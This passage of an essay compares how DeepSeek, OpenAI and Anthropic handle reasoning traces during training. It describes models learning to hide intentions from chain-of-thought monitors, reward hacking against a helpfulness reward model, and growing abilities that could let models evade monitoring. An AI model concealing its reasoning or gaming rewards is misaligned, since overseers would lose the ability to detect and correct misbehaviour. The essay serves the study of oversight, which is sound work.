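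DeepSeek doesn't report a run in which the helpfulness judge read the reasoning, so we can't tell how much hiding it from the judge helped. The closest evidence is Bhaskar and colleagues' test, in which chat scores fell when they gave the reward model the thoughts.

### A reward for keeping to one language

To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek scored every thought with a simple formula:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the thought}}$$

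It added this number to the reward for both reasoning problems and general requests, so even the thoughts that the helpfulness judge never read received some direct supervision.

A 1,000-word thought with 200 words in the wrong language scores 0.8. If a correct answer earns one point, switching entirely to the target language adds 0.2 points, as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. A policy that reasons slightly better in a mixture of languages would therefore give up some accuracy for the higher language score.

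DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. The thoughts stayed in one language with the reward but mixed languages more and more without it. The reward left math performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find thoughts in one language easier to read. The test isolates the effect of one reward on the thoughts, but it doesn't establish how much the reward reduced the performance of R1, which is nearly 100 times larger.

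The formula ignores meaning, so a thought that reveals a plan to cheat scores as well as one that conceals it. Thoughts in one language would also be easier for a person checking them to follow. However, adding 200 words of padding in the target language would inflate the example's score from 0.80 to 0.83.

### Preference rewards came late

The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. That reward model read only the final summary, but the decline could have come from worse thoughts, worse final answers or both.

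The penalty for drifting from the reference policy offered little protection. In the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the penalty's strength to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The final round kept most of these settings.

| Model | AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | AIME 2024, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
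| R1 after first imitation stage | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| R1 after second imitation stage | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 after final round | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score by 15 points but did little to improve chat performance, as with math training in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments. The largest chat gains came in the final round of training. Preference rewards probably account for much of this improvement, though that round also included more training on reasoning problems.

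The Arena-Hard gain deserves even less weight because the reward model had learned criteria close to the benchmark's. It learned them from the 66,000 pairs, which DeepSeek-V3 had compared using Arena-Hard's prompt format for judges.

### OpenAI's case for leaving thoughts unscored

OpenAI took a different position on gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI put no "direct optimization pressure" on either model's thoughts. OpenAI wanted other developers and researchers to be able to monitor the thoughts, which can help detect misbehaviour. Its earlier research had found that models trained directly against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave.

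The word "direct" matters because a score on the response still changes the thoughts. OpenAI trained these models to think at low, medium or high effort, with longer thoughts at higher settings. The model card doesn't explain how the training produced these different lengths without acting on the thoughts directly.

OpenAI acknowledges that the thoughts can contain invented claims and language that doesn't meet its safety policies, so it tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise them before showing them to users. OpenAI also says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that raw thoughts could reveal a developer's private instructions.

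According to the same guide, gpt-oss can call tools in the middle of a thought. A thought may then include a web search or code that the software runs. This makes it much harder to decide what counts as the response than it is with a poem, where the thought has no effect until the model starts writing.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed several failures to keep its models' thoughts out of the training signal. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, collects them in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought).

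According to Redwood Research, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's thoughts to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's thoughts, mostly near the end of its training. Redwood also lists an exposure involving Opus 4. Anthropic described the Mythos exposure as accidental, so it evidently meant to hide those thoughts.

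The Alignment Forum version of the post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, argues that the Mythos error greatly reduces confidence that the model's thoughts would reveal an intent to misbehave. Whether 8% matters depends on how the reward varies with the thoughts and how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the exposure is spread randomly over training, and the reward function deducts $d$ points whenever it sees a thought that admits to taking a shortcut. The average deduction is then $0.08\,d$. Under a penalty on the whole output, ideal training multiplies the odds of the admission, relative to a silent thought before the same response, by

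$$e^{-0.08\,d/\beta}$$

With a deduction of one point, the odds fall by 8% when $\beta=1$, by 55% when $\beta=0.1$, and by 98% when $\beta=0.02$. A small amount of exposure can therefore remove most admissions if the penalty is weak. If the exposure affected only some kinds of task, the effect would be stronger on those tasks and weaker on others.

These numbers assume that the reward function penalized the admissions. If the thoughts it received did not affect the reward, $d$ would be zero and the exposure would have changed nothing. The exposure alone therefore does not justify the phrase "trained against" in the title.

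### Which policy makes more sense?

Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss can read the model's thoughts, so both companies had to deal with harmful content in them. DeepSeek tried to train it out, while OpenAI left it for other developers to filter.

DeepSeek's policy makes more sense if users will read the thoughts. A person who asks for medical advice could act on a dangerous suggestion in the reasoning even if the final response leaves it out. Filters can miss such content, and people who run an open model themselves can skip the filter.

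OpenAI's policy makes more sense if the thoughts serve as evidence about the model, because a harmful thought that accurately reflects the model's reasoning is then more useful than a harmless-looking one. A judge that penalizes harmful thoughts gives the same reward to a model that has dropped a harmful plan and one that has only stopped writing it down.

DeepSeek and OpenAI disagree mostly about whether to judge thoughts by their content. DeepSeek's language reward gives a model little reason to hide a plan, and it addresses a real problem, since illegible thoughts are of little use to a monitor. Its harmlessness reward is much closer to the pressure OpenAI warns about. Neither company has published a comparison that isolates how its choice affected the content of these models' thoughts.

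Developers may want to penalise long thoughts to save computing costs, but this could make models harder to monitor, even if the penalty doesn't depend on what the thoughts contain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by thinking for longer, while being easier to monitor. It calls the additional computing cost a "monitorability tax".

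### Unscored thoughts can still become less informative

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is being deceptive. It found that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

OpenAI was more pessimistic in November 2026. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that thoughts will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. The paper examines how well models reason without writing any thoughts, and how well they can control what they write in their thoughts. Base models that predict text better could do more without thoughts, and so could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase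 control.

The two results may be compatible, because the earlier work measured how well a monitor predicted behaviour and the later work measured abilities that could help a model avoid monitoring. A model may have such an ability but rarely use it, and OpenAI calls these measures imperfect. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also reports reduced monitorability, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

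If OpenAI is right, hiding a model's thoughts from the judge removes only one of the pressures on those thoughts. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning has less need to put its real considerations in the thought, even if nobody penalises it for doing so. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. Such testing seems more reliable than assuming unscored thoughts will stay informative.

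### Checking the developers' accounts

Developers' reports are good evidence of what they intended and decent evidence of what they did. But an error like Anthropic's can go unnoticed for a long time, during which a company may sincerely describe a rule that its software doesn't implement.

Outside inspection may help. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, relevant training data and records of interventions in training.

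Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent evidence to publish anything based on conversations with employees.
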